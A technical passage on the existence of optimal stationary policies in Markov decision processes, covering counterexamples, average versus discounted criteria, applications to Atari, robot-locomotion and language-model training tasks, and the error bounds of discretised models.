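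In a negative problem V ≤ 0, so E[V(sₙ)] is never positive and every conserving policy is optimal. With finitely many actions in each state, a conserving policy exists, so an optimal stationary policy exists too. With infinitely many actions, every stationary policy can be far from optimal. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, recounts an example with three states. In state a the agent picks a number n. With probability 1/n it loses a dollar and the process ends in state c. Otherwise it goes to b and from there back to a. Under any stationary policy the risk is the same on every pass, so the agent eventually loses the dollar and the policy's value is −1. If the agent instead halves the risk on each pass, it can make the probability of ever losing as small as it likes by starting with a small enough risk, so V(a) = 0.

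With discounting, a stationary policy would do almost as well in this example, because a small constant risk does little harm over the finite horizon that γ effectively imposes. Feinberg's survey shows that in countable-state problems where the expected sum of positive rewards is finite under every policy, near-optimal policies need to be nonstationary only in states, such as state a, where V = 0 and no conserving action exists.

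In a positive problem, the difficulty is that value can stay in the future forever. Peerzada gives an example of Blackwell's in which an agent in state n can cash in for 2ⁿ − 1 or gamble, moving to state n+1 or to ruin with probability 1/2 each. Waiting k rounds before cashing in is worth

(2^(n+k) − 1)/2^k = 2ⁿ − 2^(−k),

so V(n) = 2ⁿ. A deterministic stationary policy that cashes in at state n falls short by 1 there. If it cashes in nowhere, it earns nothing. So no such policy is ε-optimal for any ε < 1.

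Randomising helps in this example. If the agent cashes in with the same small probability c in every state, its value is 2ⁿ − 2c/(1+c), so the policy is near-optimal from every starting state, although the agent almost always ends in ruin. But randomising doesn't always help. In the Hordijk–Tijms example of the previous section, treating γ as the probability of surviving each step turns the discounted problem into a positive total-reward problem with finite values, where no stationary policy, randomised or not, is ε-optimal.

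Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, showed that in a positive problem with countably many states and finite values, for every ε > 0 some stationary policy still earns at least (1−ε)V(s) from every state s. In Blackwell's example, the stationary policy that cashes in from state N onwards loses at most a fraction 2^(−N) of the value.

Ornstein's theorem also implies that if an optimal policy exists from every state, a stationary one does. If we discard every action that is not conserving, V stays the same, because the optimal policies never use those actions. Applying the theorem to the remaining actions with ε = 1/2 gives a stationary policy φ with V ≤ 2V_φ. The expected value of V_φ(sₙ) is the expected reward under φ after the first n steps, which tends to 0 because the total is finite. So E[V(sₙ)] also tends to 0, and φ is both conserving and equalising,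 and therefore optimal.

The percentage guarantee doesn't extend to uncountable state spaces. Ornstein constructed an example where the agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from every state, but every stationary policy has some state from which it succeeds with probability below 1/2. For Borel problems, Feinberg reports that Frid proved a version that holds from almost every starting state. Blackwell and Ramachandran found a counterexample showing that universally measurable policies are not enough to turn "almost every" into "every" here, although they were enough in the discounted case.

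### When discounted and average reward disagree

Discounted values converge to the best average reward in the settling and leaving chains, but not in another of Ross's examples, restated here for rewards. An agent walks along a path and receives a reward of 1 per step. After any number n of steps, it can take an exit, which gives 2 per step for the next n steps and nothing after that. Walking forever has average reward 1, and taking any exit has average reward 0.

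The discounted reward from an exit after n steps, multiplied by 1−γ, is

(1 − γⁿ) + 2γⁿ(1 − γⁿ) = 1 + γⁿ − 2γ^(2n).

This is largest when γⁿ is about 1/4, where it equals 9/8. At γ = 0.99 the agent exits after about 138 steps. The discount-optimal agent eventually takes an exit however close γ is to 1, and so gets an average reward of 0 when an average of 1 was available.

A third criterion is the average reward over a fixed horizon of T steps. The best plan is then to exit after T/2 steps, which yields 3/2 per step. The optimal value therefore tends to 3/2 for the finite horizon as T grows and to 9/8 for discounting as γ approaches 1, while the optimal long-run average is 1. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin that has the same property, with countably many states, finitely many actions and deterministic transitions. In that example, no policy is close to optimal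 for every γ near 1 and every long finite horizon at once.

Even a Blackwell-optimal policy can fail to be average-optimal. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives a counterexample with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. To see how this can happen, suppose the agent chooses once between a steady reward of 0.4 per step and the stream of doubling blocks from the start of this section. Discounting smooths the stream's swings, so for γ near 1 it is worth about 0.5 per step, and choosing it is Blackwell optimal. But its average reward is only 1/3, so choosing the steady reward is average-optimal.

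The problem is less severe in finite POMDPs. Rosenberg and colleagues proved that in every finite POMDP the discounted and finite-horizon values converge to the same limit, and that for every ε > 0 a single policy is ε-optimal for all γ close enough to 1 and all long enough horizons. Their policy is randomised and depends on more than the current belief. They leave open whether a deterministic policy that depends only on the belief would also work.

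### Weighting time in other ways

Changing how the criterion weighs time can also leave a finite MDP without an optimal policy. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) assigns a weight to every set of time steps. The weights of two disjoint sets add up, all steps together have weight 1, and each single step has weight 0. One such weighting comes from long-run frequency and gives the average reward.

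Abraham Neyman's results imply that every finite MDP has an optimal deterministic stationary policy if the weighting respects the time value of money, meaning that a reward stream is worth at least as much as another if its running total is never behind. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. In the counterexample, the agent chooses at every odd step whether to earn 1 at that step or at the next, and earns 0 at the other. The weighting spreads half of its total weight evenly over the odd steps and concentrates the other half on the multiples of 2ⁿ, for every n at once, which is possible only because the weighting need not be countably additive.

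If the agent delays its reward just before each multiple of 2ⁿ and otherwise takes it immediately, it gets 1 − 2^(−n). To get exactly 1, it would have to lose nothing on the odd steps, so it would have to delay with long-run frequency zero. But then it would collect nothing from the other half of the weight. A randomised policy cannot get exactly 1 either.

That weighting is artificial, but Flesch and colleagues give a simpler case that a designer might create. The criterion is half the average reward plus half a discounted reward, with γ = 1/2 and discount weights that sum to 1. The agent earns 1 per step until it makes a one-time switch, which earns 0 and then yields 3/2 per step forever. Switching at step n gives 5/4 − 2^(−n)/4, and never switching gives 1. Switching later is always better, but never switching is worse than switching at any step, so no policy is optimal even though there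 are only two states.

### Conditions that restore an optimal stationary policy

For average reward, the counterpart of the Bellman equation is

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + E h(s′) ],

where g is a constant, the best average reward, and h(s) measures the advantage of starting in s. Derman proved that if the equation has a solution with h bounded, any stationary policy that attains the maximum is optimal. Under any policy, the expected reward at each step is at most g plus the expected drop in h. Summing over n steps gives

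expected total reward ≤ ng + h(s₀) − E[h(sₙ)].

When we divide by n, the terms with h vanish as n grows, so no policy averages more than g. If a policy attains the maximum, the inequalities become equalities and it averages exactly g.

The function h must be bounded. In the parking example, the equation holds with g = −1/3, h(0) = 0, h(i) = (2^i + 2)/3 and h(i′) = 2^i/3, and g is the correct optimum. Climbing attains the maximum in every state i ≥ 1, but an agent that always climbs averages −1/2, the worst any stationary policy can do. As in the positive total-reward problems, the agent keeps moving toward states of higher value without ever collecting that value.

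Differences between discounted values can give us a bounded h. Suppose the actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and a single bound on |V(s) − V(z)| holds for all states s and z and all discount factors in some sequence tending to 1. Ross shows that the differences then converge, along a subsequence, to a bounded h that solves the equation, and that any limit of the discount-optimal policies along such a sequence is average-optimal. In the leaving chain, the gap in V between state 1 and states far along the chain grows from about 18 at γ = 0.99 to almost 200 at γ = 0.9999, so the condition fails.

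Recurrence keeps the differences bounded. The discount-optimal policies only need to reach some fixed state within N expected steps, with the same N for every policy and start. The choice of start then matters only until the agent reaches that state. A simple Doeblin condition guarantees this by requiring that, from every state and under every action, the next state is a fixed state z with probability at least α > 0. The expected time to reach z is then at most 1/α.

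Under this condition, average reward reduces to discounted reward. Suppose a simulator resets to z with probability 0.01 after every step. Ross divides time into cycles between resets. A cycle lasts 100 steps on average and reaches its t-th step with probability 0.99^(t−1). The average reward of a stationary policy therefore equals 0.01 times its discounted value from z at γ = 0.99 in the simulator without resets. An optimal stationary policy then exists by the discounted existence theorem for countable states and finitely many actions.

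The bound on the time has to be uniform. In the parking example, every policy returns to state 0 in finite expected time from every start, but from i′ this takes 2^i steps. *Denumerable Undiscounted Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards* (Federgruen, Schweitzer and Tijms, 1983) does without a uniform bound. It instead requires a finite set of states that the agent reaches in finite expected time from each start, with a bound that holds for all stationary policies but may depend on the start. The recurrent states in that set must also be able to reach one another under some policy. With rewards bounded above and suitable continuity, the optimality equation then has a solution, but proving that a stationary policy is optimal requires a separate regularity condition on h.

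Xia and colleagues instead use compactness. Two deterministic stationary policies count as close if they choose the same actions on a long initial stretch of states. With finitely many actions in each state, the set of all such policies is compact, so if the average reward is a continuous function of the policy, it attains its maximum. In the leaving chain, continuity fails at "always leave" because this policy earns 0, while a policy that leaves the first k states and then stays earns at least 1 − 1/k. If leaving earned 1 instead of 0, the average reward would be continuous for an agent that starts in state 1, and "always leave" would be optimal. The theorem compares only deterministic stationary policies, so a safety proof that also covers policies with memory needs a further argument that those do no better.

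On Borel spaces, Yu's 2020 paper replaces the equation by an inequality,

g + h(s) ≤ supₐ [ r(s,a) + E h(s′) ],

restated here for rewards. If g is the best average reward and h is bounded above, the same summation shows that a stationary policy within ε of the supremum at every state averages at least g − ε. Earlier proofs of the inequality assumed compactness and continuity. Yu instead bounds the differences between discounted values and requires, among other things, that for each state a single finite measure dominate the next-state distributions of suitable sets of actions. Gaussian noise around a mean that stays within a bounded range satisfies this domination condition. Deterministic dynamics violate it if the agent can choose its next state from a continuum, because the measure would have to give weight 1 to every point.

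Yu's 2021 results still answer the first of the five questions without any such structure. For bounded rewards, the best average reward is an upper semianalytic function of the starting state, and for every ε > 0 there is a universally measurable ε-optimal policy. This policy may have to randomise and to depend on the starting state and the time as well as the current state. The best average reward is the same from almost every starting state if the state space also has a suitable measure such that, from every state, some policy reaches each set of positive measure with probability 1.

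Yu also studies a stricter criterion, which takes the worst average over all windows of n steps and then lets n grow. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step except the k steps starting at time 2^k, for each k, its ordinary average reward is 1. Its value under the stricter criterion is 0, because the stretches without reward become arbitrarily long. A guarantee on ordinary average reward therefore allows arbitrarily long periods of bad behaviour, if they become rare enough.

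## Deciding which conditions a deep reinforcement learning task meets

The existence results so far place conditions on actions, rewards, time and continuity. Whether a training task meets them depends on its code, and the documentation often covers only some of the relevant details. We consider three typical tasks: an Atari game, a simulated running robot, and a language model that learns from scores on its own text.

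Farama Foundation's *Environments* documents the Atari games. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* specifies the robot task, which comes from Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning tasks. The agent sets six joint torques on a two-dimensional body and earns reward for running forward. In the language task, the state is the text so far, each action appends a token (a word or part of one), and a grader scores the finished text.

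| | Atari game | Half Cheetah | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | At most 18 | Six torques, each in [−1, 1] | One token from a finite vocabulary |
| Rewards | Points, bounded because the console is finite | Forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action; no stated bound | Usually one bounded score at the end |
| Time | The algorithm sets the discount; some games can stall forever | Never terminates; cut off after 1,000 steps | Usually undiscounted, with a cap on length |
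| Dynamics | Deterministic, apart from randomly repeated actions | Deterministic; continuity depends on the contact settings | Deterministic: the token joins the text |
| Observation | A screen image, which is not the full state | Positions and velocities, nearly the full state | The whole text, but not what the grader or user knows |
| Optimal stationary policy on the full state | Yes, with discounting | With discounting, ε-optimal if rewards are under control, and exactly optimal if the dynamics are also continuous | Yes, even without discounting if length is capped |

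### The two tasks with discrete actions

The Atari game needs no continuity check because it has finitely many actions and bounded rewards. Its state has to include the previously executed action, since current versions by default repeat that action with probability 25% instead of executing the one the agent chose.

If we drop the discount, it matters whether the agent can stall. In Breakout, if the player never presses the fire button, the screen stays still, no reward arrives and the episode never ends. A theorem that assumes every policy eventually ends the episode therefore doesn't cover this game. In a game that deducts points, an agent that expects to lose can secure a total of zero by never starting.

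The language task is a finite MDP if the text has a maximum length. Each text has only one possible predecessor, so the states form a tree, which also matters for the power-seeking theorems. No text occurs twice in an episode, so requiring a policy to be stationary rules nothing out. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about beliefs that never repeat.

Without a cap or a discount, the language task can lack an optimal policy, as the settling chain does. If a grader gives a reward of 1 − 1/n for an answer of n tokens, a longer answer always scores higher. Many training runs also subtract a penalty when the model's token probabilities drift from those of an earlier version. This penalty depends on the policy as well as on the state and action, so the objective is no longer an expected sum of fixed rewards. The optimal policy for this objective is usually randomised, and theorems about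 deterministic optimal policies don't apply.

### Torque limits and unbounded speed

Half Cheetah meets the compactness condition because its action set is a closed, bounded box. So does the larger robot in Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, whose actions each consist of 17 torques between −0.4 and 0.4. Without torque limits, whether a best action exists depends on the penalty for torque. Suppose a torque a adds ca to the forward reward, for some c > 0, and incurs a penalty of 0.1a². The best torque is then 5c, because the penalty keeps good actions within a bounded range. If a user removes the torque limits and also sets the penalty weight to zero, which the library allows, more torque always earns more reward and no best action exists.

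The reward may be unbounded, because the documentation puts no limit on speed, although the penalty never exceeds 0.6. In an idealised robot, bounded torques can raise the speed by only a fixed amount per step, so a large constant plus the speed can serve as a weight function to control unbounded rewards. Simulation errors can invalidate this argument by creating energy. MuJoCo's *Computation*, which documents the physics engine that simulates the robot, describes how the engine resets the state when positions or velocities become unacceptably large. This reset limits the speed but adds a discontinuity at the threshold.

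Whether the stationary theory applies also depends on what the 1,000-step limit means. If the objective is the total reward over exactly 1,000 steps, the best action depends on the time left. Near the end, for example, the robot can throw itself forward because a fall no longer loses it any reward. The observations don't include the time left, so a stationary policy can't adjust to it. If the limit only interrupts an endless discounted task, the stationary theory applies.

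### Deterministic simulators and contact

A deterministic simulator computes the next state as g(s,a), so its transition kernel puts probability 1 on that point. The kernel is weakly continuous if g is continuous, as in the earlier example where the next state is s + a.

For a deterministic robot whose actions form a connected set, such as a box of torques, setwise continuity fails unless the action has no effect on the next state. Fix s, let actions aₙ converge to a, and let B contain only the point g(s,a). The probability of landing in B is 1 under a, and under aₙ it is 1 if g(s,aₙ) = g(s,a) and 0 otherwise. Setwise convergence therefore requires g(s,aₙ) to equal g(s,a) from some n onwards. Because the action set is connected, this forces g(s,·) to be constant. That leaves the weak-continuity theorem, which requires continuity in the state as well as the action.

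Contact is the main threat to that continuity. *A Smooth Analytical Formulation of Collision Detection and Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) describes contact as an event that makes velocity and acceleration discontinuous. Suppose each step lasts one second and a puck slides at 1 metre per second towards a wall, from which it bounces without losing speed. The puck's velocity after the step is 1 if the wall is slightly more than a metre away and −1 if it is slightly less, so a small change in position produces a jump in the next state.

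Soft contact models let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that depends on the overlap and the speed. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) notes that they can avoid discontinuities. Whether they do so in discrete time depends on their parameters. In MuJoCo, contact forces switch on when the distance between two surfaces falls to a set margin. In the simplest case, with no other forces, the resulting acceleration is

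d · (b·v + k·p),

where v is the speed of approach, p the depth past the margin, b a damping coefficient, k a stiffness, and d a number between 0 and 1 called the impedance. At the margin p is 0, but the damping term is not. With d = 0.9, b = 50 per second, v = 1 metre per second and a time step of 0.01 seconds, a body at the margin slows by 0.45 metres per second in one step, and a body just outside it doesn't slow at all.

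The jump shrinks in proportion to the time step. A designer can also make the jump small by letting the impedance rise from near zero with depth, though the impedance has to stay positive. So Half Cheetah's continuity depends on the contact parameters in its model file.

Discrete time can also remove a discontinuity. Under the usual law of friction, the force reverses abruptly when sliding changes direction. According to the locomotion paper, a time-stepping simulator applies just enough force to a slowly sliding contact to stop it by the end of the step.

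Exploration noise can also ensure that an optimum exists. Suppose the agent chooses a vector m of mean torques in a compact box, and the Gaussian noise around m counts as part of the environment. For a fixed state, a small change in m changes the probability of each set of torques only slightly, with the same bound for all sets. This is continuity in total variation, which is stronger than setwise continuity. Passing the torques through the simulator cannot increase these differences, even if g is discontinuous. The new kernel is therefore setwise continuous in m, and with bounded rewards an optimal stationary policy for choosing m exists.

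The noise has to be added before the collision, because if it is added to the puck's velocity afterwards, the mean velocity still jumps between 1 and −1. As with the throttle, adding noise changes the problem, so the resulting policy is optimal for a robot whose torques are always noisy.

### Partial observation and belief states

A single Atari frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, and some objects flicker in and out of view. The Farama Foundation's example code for multiplayer Atari games therefore stacks four frames. The stack is still only part of the history, and we need the full construction of the belief MDP to see what information it can leave out.

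Suppose the hidden state x changes to x′ with probability P(x′ | x,a), and the agent then observes y with probability O(y | x′). An agent with belief z updates it by Bayes' rule:

z′(x′) = O(y | x′) · Σₓ P(x′ | x,a) z(x) / Pr(y | z,a).

The sum is the probability of each next state before the observation, the factor O(y | x′) weights that state by the probability of observing y there, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of y depends only on z and a, so the beliefs form an MDP on a continuum of states, with reward Σₓ r(x,a) z(x). An optimal policy for the belief MDP yields an optimal policy for the original problem. But a policy that is stationary in the belief may depend on the whole history of observations (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2017, *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost*).

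In one example, the hidden state is "left" or "right", each with probability 1/2, and never changes. At each step the agent gets a reading that is correct with probability 0.8. It can wait for another reading or make one final guess, which earns 1 if correct and −9 if wrong.

A policy that sees only the latest reading guesses correctly at most 80% of the time, so a guess is worth at most 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and its best option is never to guess, for a value of 0. The belief depends on how many more readings favour one state than the other. When that lead is k, the favoured state has probability 4^k/(4^k + 1). A policy that guesses at a lead of three needs about five readings on average, is right with probability 64/65, and earns about 0.85 before discounting. An agent that remembers only the last three readings and guesses when they agree is right 97% of the time and earns about 0.70.

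If an agent sees only the latest observation, it may also need to randomise. Suppose it starts on one side or the other of a goal, and both sides look alike. An agent that always moves in the same direction will miss the goal from one side, but one that chooses its direction by tossing a coin at each step will eventually reach it from either. The optimal deterministic stationary policy in the finite theorem is a function of the state, and there may be no equivalent function of the observation.

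*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) reviews results on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Under mild conditions, Q-learning converges even if it treats the latest observation as the state, but the limit may not be meaningful. If it uses a window of recent observations instead, the loss in performance has an explicit bound that depends on the window's length, provided that errors in the initial belief fade over time.

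With finitely many actions, observations and hidden states, the belief MDP needs no continuity check. In continuous problems it needs one of its own. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) gives two sets of conditions that make the belief kernel weakly continuous:

- The state dynamics are weakly continuous, and the distribution of observations is continuous in total variation.
- The state dynamics are continuous in total variation, and the distribution of observations doesn't depend on the action.

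*Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) still relies on conditions of this kind. A counterexample in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2014) shows that weak continuity of both the dynamics and the observations is not enough.

A sensor with adjustable gain illustrates the failure. The hidden state x is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The agent picks a gain a in [0,1], incurs a penalty of a, reads the exact value ax, and then guesses x for a reward of 1 if correct. Any positive gain reveals x, so the total discounted reward is γ − a. A gain of zero reveals nothing and yields γ/2. The supremum is γ, and no policy attains it, although the set of gains is compact and both the penalty and the reading vary continuously with a. Adding Gaussian noise to the reading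 restores an optimum, because a tiny gain then reveals very little about x.

A deterministic simulator with a noise-free camera generally satisfies neither set of conditions. An optimal policy may still exist, but these theorems don't guarantee one.

### The argument that computers are finite

One can object that none of this matters, since every training run takes place on a computer. The simulator, its random-number generator, the observations and the actions all occupy finitely many bits, so with discounting the finite theorem applies to the machine's full state, whatever the contact model or the torque limits. No program can compute the reward in Luzin's example, because it would have to check infinitely many digits. The real-number model only approximates the program, so a counterexample that exists only among the real numbers reveals no fault in the program. Even a physical robot has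 digital sensors and motors, so over any fixed number of steps its policy is a map between finite sets.

This argument is correct, and it removes the measurability problem for simulated tasks. It helps much less with quantitative guarantees. Half Cheetah's 17 observations, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow up to 2^544 states, or about 6 × 10^163. The documentation specifies 64-bit numbers, which allow up to 2^1088. An Atari console's 128 bytes of memory allow 2^1024. A simulator running a billion steps per second for the age of the universe would take about 4 × 10^26 steps. At these sizes, guarantees that require visiting every state are useless, and so are error bounds that grow with the number of states.

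The optimum can also be an artefact of rounding. The machine described earlier earns a reward equal to its throttle setting and breaks at 1. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, an optimal setting exists because there is a largest number below 1, which is 1 − 2^(−24). With 64-bit numbers, the optimal setting is 1 − 2^(−53). The margin an optimal agent keeps below the breaking point therefore depends on the number format.

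Thresholds on the discount factor have the same problem. If we cut the settling chain off at a million states, a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, but it is optimal only when γ exceeds about 1 − 10^(−12). A theorem about γ "close enough to 1" therefore applies to the truncated chain only at discount factors closer to 1 than anyone uses.

The machine's full state also includes the random-number generator. An optimal policy on that state would predict every "random" event. The agent can't see the generator, so the task is again partially observed.

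A theorem for general state spaces is useful even for a finite program, because its constants cannot depend on the number of states. If a result holds only for finite state spaces, its proof may rely on a state count like 2^544.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Even when an optimal policy exists, a trained network can fall short of it. The best policy the network can represent may be suboptimal, and training may fail to find that policy.

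Contact creates the first kind of gap. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017) shows that optimal policies inherit the non-smoothness of contact dynamics and can be discontinuous. An obstacle has a similar effect. Suppose a vehicle must steer at least 0.5 to the left or right to avoid a rock, and it's best to go left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. A network that outputs a steering angle is a continuous function of position, so its output must be zero at some position, and the vehicle hits the rock from there. More training can narrow the band of bad positions but never remove it. Such a policy can do well from almost every start, but it is not ε-optimal from every start for small ε.

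Networks that output probabilities over discrete actions avoid this problem, because the probability of steering left can fall continuously from 1 to 0 while every action the vehicle takes is safe. Atari agents and language models are therefore less vulnerable than robot controllers that output a single torque vector. Many robot controllers also pass their outputs through a function whose values lie strictly between −1 and 1, so in exact arithmetic they can never apply full torque, even when it is the only optimal action.

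The second gap can be large even in a finite problem. The finite theorem guarantees an optimal policy for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. Yet Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that the game was notoriously difficult for AI agents and had only recently been solved. They also warn that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

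Mathematical continuity doesn't make training easy either. Some methods differentiate through the simulator to work out how to change the policy. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) found that this can hurt when the dynamics are stiff, chaotic or nearly discontinuous, and that the variance of the gradient estimates doesn't reveal their bias. A very stiff but continuous contact model can satisfy the existence theorem and still give such a method misleading gradients. Newer methods, surveyed in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), shorten the horizon, smooth the dynamics or switch to another estimate when the gradients look unreliable.

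Convergence proofs exist for simpler learners. Kara and colleagues divide the states and actions into cells and run Q-learning on the cells. If the action space is compact, the rewards are bounded and continuous, and the kernel is weakly continuous, then under some further technical conditions the learned policies approach optimality as the cells shrink. But with ten cells per dimension, Half Cheetah would have 10^17 state cells and 10^6 action cells. Kara and colleagues note that convergence proofs are typically missing for neural networks.

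Recent theory describes how networks change during training more than the result of training. Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026), in *From Ticks to Flows*, study a policy network and a value network that learn together in continuous time. They assume that the dynamics and rewards are smooth, and that policies are smooth with bounded slope. Their networks have one hidden layer, are linearised around the initial weights, and are made infinitely wide. As the learning rate tends to zero, five time-dependent variables describe how one training step changes the distribution of states, up to an error term. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches an optimum, although in their experiment an agent learns a near-optimal policy for a standard toy control problem. The smoothness assumptions also exclude hard contact. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*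 (2025) is similar in scope and gives an equation for how a wide linearised network's action at a fixed state changes during training.

Training may also use a different kind of policy from the one in the theorem. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) observes that the usual goal is a deterministic policy, but that most continuous-time methods rely on stochastic ones. Its method trains a deterministic policy directly and was more stable in experiments, but again this doesn't show how far the learned policy is from the optimum.

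A safety theorem can allow for both gaps by assuming only a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does this in its single-step setting. If the learned objective is off by at most ε₁ and the agent's policy falls short of the best possible by at most ε₂, the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times ε₂ + 4ε₁. The bound doesn't require an optimal policy to exist, and ε₂ covers both what the network cannot represent and what training failed to find. Applying the bound still requires an estimate of ε₂ for the trained network, which none of the training theory above provides for a robot with hard contacts or for a language model.

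## Locating where a proof uses finiteness

The fifth question asks where else a theorem's proof uses finiteness. To answer it, we have to read the proof itself.

### How to read a finite proof

To find where a proof uses finiteness, a reader can start with the claim and note whether it compares values, counts things or names a particular policy. The reader then marks every step of the proof that would need an extra reason if there were infinitely many states or actions. Authors usually write "let a be the best action" or "after enough steps" at these points, rather than "by finiteness". For each marked step, the reader looks for a replacement and writes down the condition it requires. The last check is whether any constant grows with the number of states.

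If a replacement fails, the theorem may still have another proof. One way to find out is to build the simplest infinite MDP that violates the missing condition and test the claim there.

| Finite ingredient | Typical wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | "Take the state where the difference is largest" | A supremum, plus measurable selection if the proof builds a policy |
| Finitely many policies | "Take the best of these policies" | A compact set of policies and a criterion that is continuous on it |
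| Counting | "At least half of the cases" | A measure that the proof's symmetries leave unchanged |
| Smallest positive gap | "Let δ be the smallest difference" | A uniform margin, added as an assumption |
| Eventual cycle | "Some state must repeat" | A recurrence condition |
| Matrix algebra | "Invert the matrix", "the optimum lies at a corner" | Convexity or functional analysis |

**Maximum.** On a finite space, we can prove that the Bellman equation has only one solution by taking the state where two solutions differ most. If they differ by d there, the contraction argument gives d ≤ γd, so d = 0. On an infinite space, the same argument works with the supremum of the differences, provided that it is finite. In the stopping example by Hordijk and Tijms, the supremum can be infinite, and the function cγ^(−i) solves the Bellman equation for every c ≥ 1.

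**Finitely many policies.** With countably many states and two actions in each, the deterministic stationary policies form a compact set, as in the theorem of Xia and colleagues. Every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges state by state, because infinitely many of its terms agree in state 1, infinitely many of those also agree in state 2, and so on. With discounting and bounded rewards, the value from a fixed start is continuous under this convergence, because the early steps determine almost all of the value and, with probability close to 1, stay within a finite set of states. A best policy from that start therefore exists. Average reward may lack this continuity, as in the leaving chain.

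A proof can use finiteness by counting cases. Exactly half of the numbers from 1 to 2n are even, but counting doesn't define "half" of all positive integers, because doubling pairs each one with a different even number. A proof that pairs cases by symmetry needs a measure that the symmetry preserves. Rotation preserves the uniform distribution on a circle, but shifting preserves no probability distribution on the integers, because every integer would have the same probability and the total would be 0 or infinite.

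**Smallest positive gap.** In a finite MDP, there is some δ > 0 such that every deterministic stationary policy within less than δ of optimal is itself optimal. Suppose instead that one state has actions a in [0,1] with reward a. The action 1 is optimal, but other actions fall short by arbitrarily small amounts, so no δ works unless we assume a gap, for instance by removing the actions between 0.9 and 1.

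**Eventual cycle.** A deterministic system with n states repeats one within n steps and then cycles forever. On an infinite state space this can fail. A walker who always steps right along the integers never repeats a state, and neither does a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, although the point keeps coming back arbitrarily close to its start. Proofs about long-run averages on infinite state spaces therefore need an explicit condition on how quickly the process returns to some common region.

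**Matrix algebra.** The value of a stationary policy solves a linear system, which we can solve in the finite case by inverting a matrix. With discounting and bounded rewards, the series r + γPr + γ²P²r + … gives the solution on any state space. Arguments that count dimensions can fail in infinite dimensions. For example, every injective square matrix is surjective, but the shift from (x₁, x₂, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …) is injective and never reaches (1, 0, 0, …). Occupancy measures form a polytope in the finite case and a convex set more generally, with extreme points in place of corners. For one state with actions in [0,1], the extreme occupancy measures come from the policies that always take the same action. There is a continuum of these policies, and one of them maximizes a continuous reward because [0,1] is compact.

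### The error of a discretised model

One shortcut avoids most of this work by dividing the state space into cells, applying the finite theorem to the resulting finite MDP, and letting the cells shrink. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) uses this method for an agent that tries to influence how its opponents learn. It combines a guarantee for a discretised problem with a bound on the distance to the continuous one. Such bounds go back at least to a 1991 theorem by Chow and Tsitsiklis. According to *CORL* (2012), the theorem shows that, under Lipschitz and other assumptions, cells with sides of order ε give a value function within ε of the true one.

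A version of the bound has a short proof. Suppose the value function V has Lipschitz constant L, so V differs between two states by at most L times the distance between them. Pick a representative point in each cell, and let h be the cell radius, so that every state lies within h of its representative. The finite model uses the reward and dynamics at each cell's representative y and rounds each next state to the representative of its cell. Let v be the model's value function, extended to be constant on each cell, and let e be the supremum of |v − V|.

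At a representative y, v(y) = (Tv)(y) and V(y) = (TV)(y), so the two differ by at most γe. Moving from y to another state s in the same cell leaves v unchanged and changes V by at most Lh. Hence

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ γe + Lh.

Taking the supremum over s gives e ≤ γe + Lh, and therefore

e ≤ Lh/(1−γ).

We still need L. Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant K₁ in the state, for every action. Suppose also that the kernel has constant K₂ in Wasserstein distance: for a fixed action, moving the state by a distance d changes the expected next value of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 by at most K₂d. If f has constant c, then Tf has constant at most K₁ + γK₂c. Iterating from the zero function gives

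L ≤ K₁(1 + γK₂ + (γK₂)² + …) = K₁/(1−γK₂),

provided that γK₂ < 1. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, use this argument in their analysis of convergence rates.

With K₁ = K₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, L is 10 and the error is at most 100h, so h = 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 0.1. If the state space is a unit cube and we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, each cell has side 0.002, so there are 500 cells along each dimension.

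A good estimate of the value does not by itself guarantee a good policy. The model's optimal policy takes one action throughout each cell, and we have to run it in the original problem. Kara and colleagues bound its shortfall by

2K₁ / ((1−γ)²(1−γK₂))

times the largest cell diameter. They use the diameter because their model averages rewards and dynamics over each cell instead of reading them off at one point. In the example the factor is 2,000, so a shortfall of 0.1 requires cells of side 0.00005.

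| Dimensions | Cells for a value error of 0.1 | Cells for a policy shortfall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| 17, as in Half Cheetah's observations | 7.6 × 10^45 | 1.3 × 10^73 |

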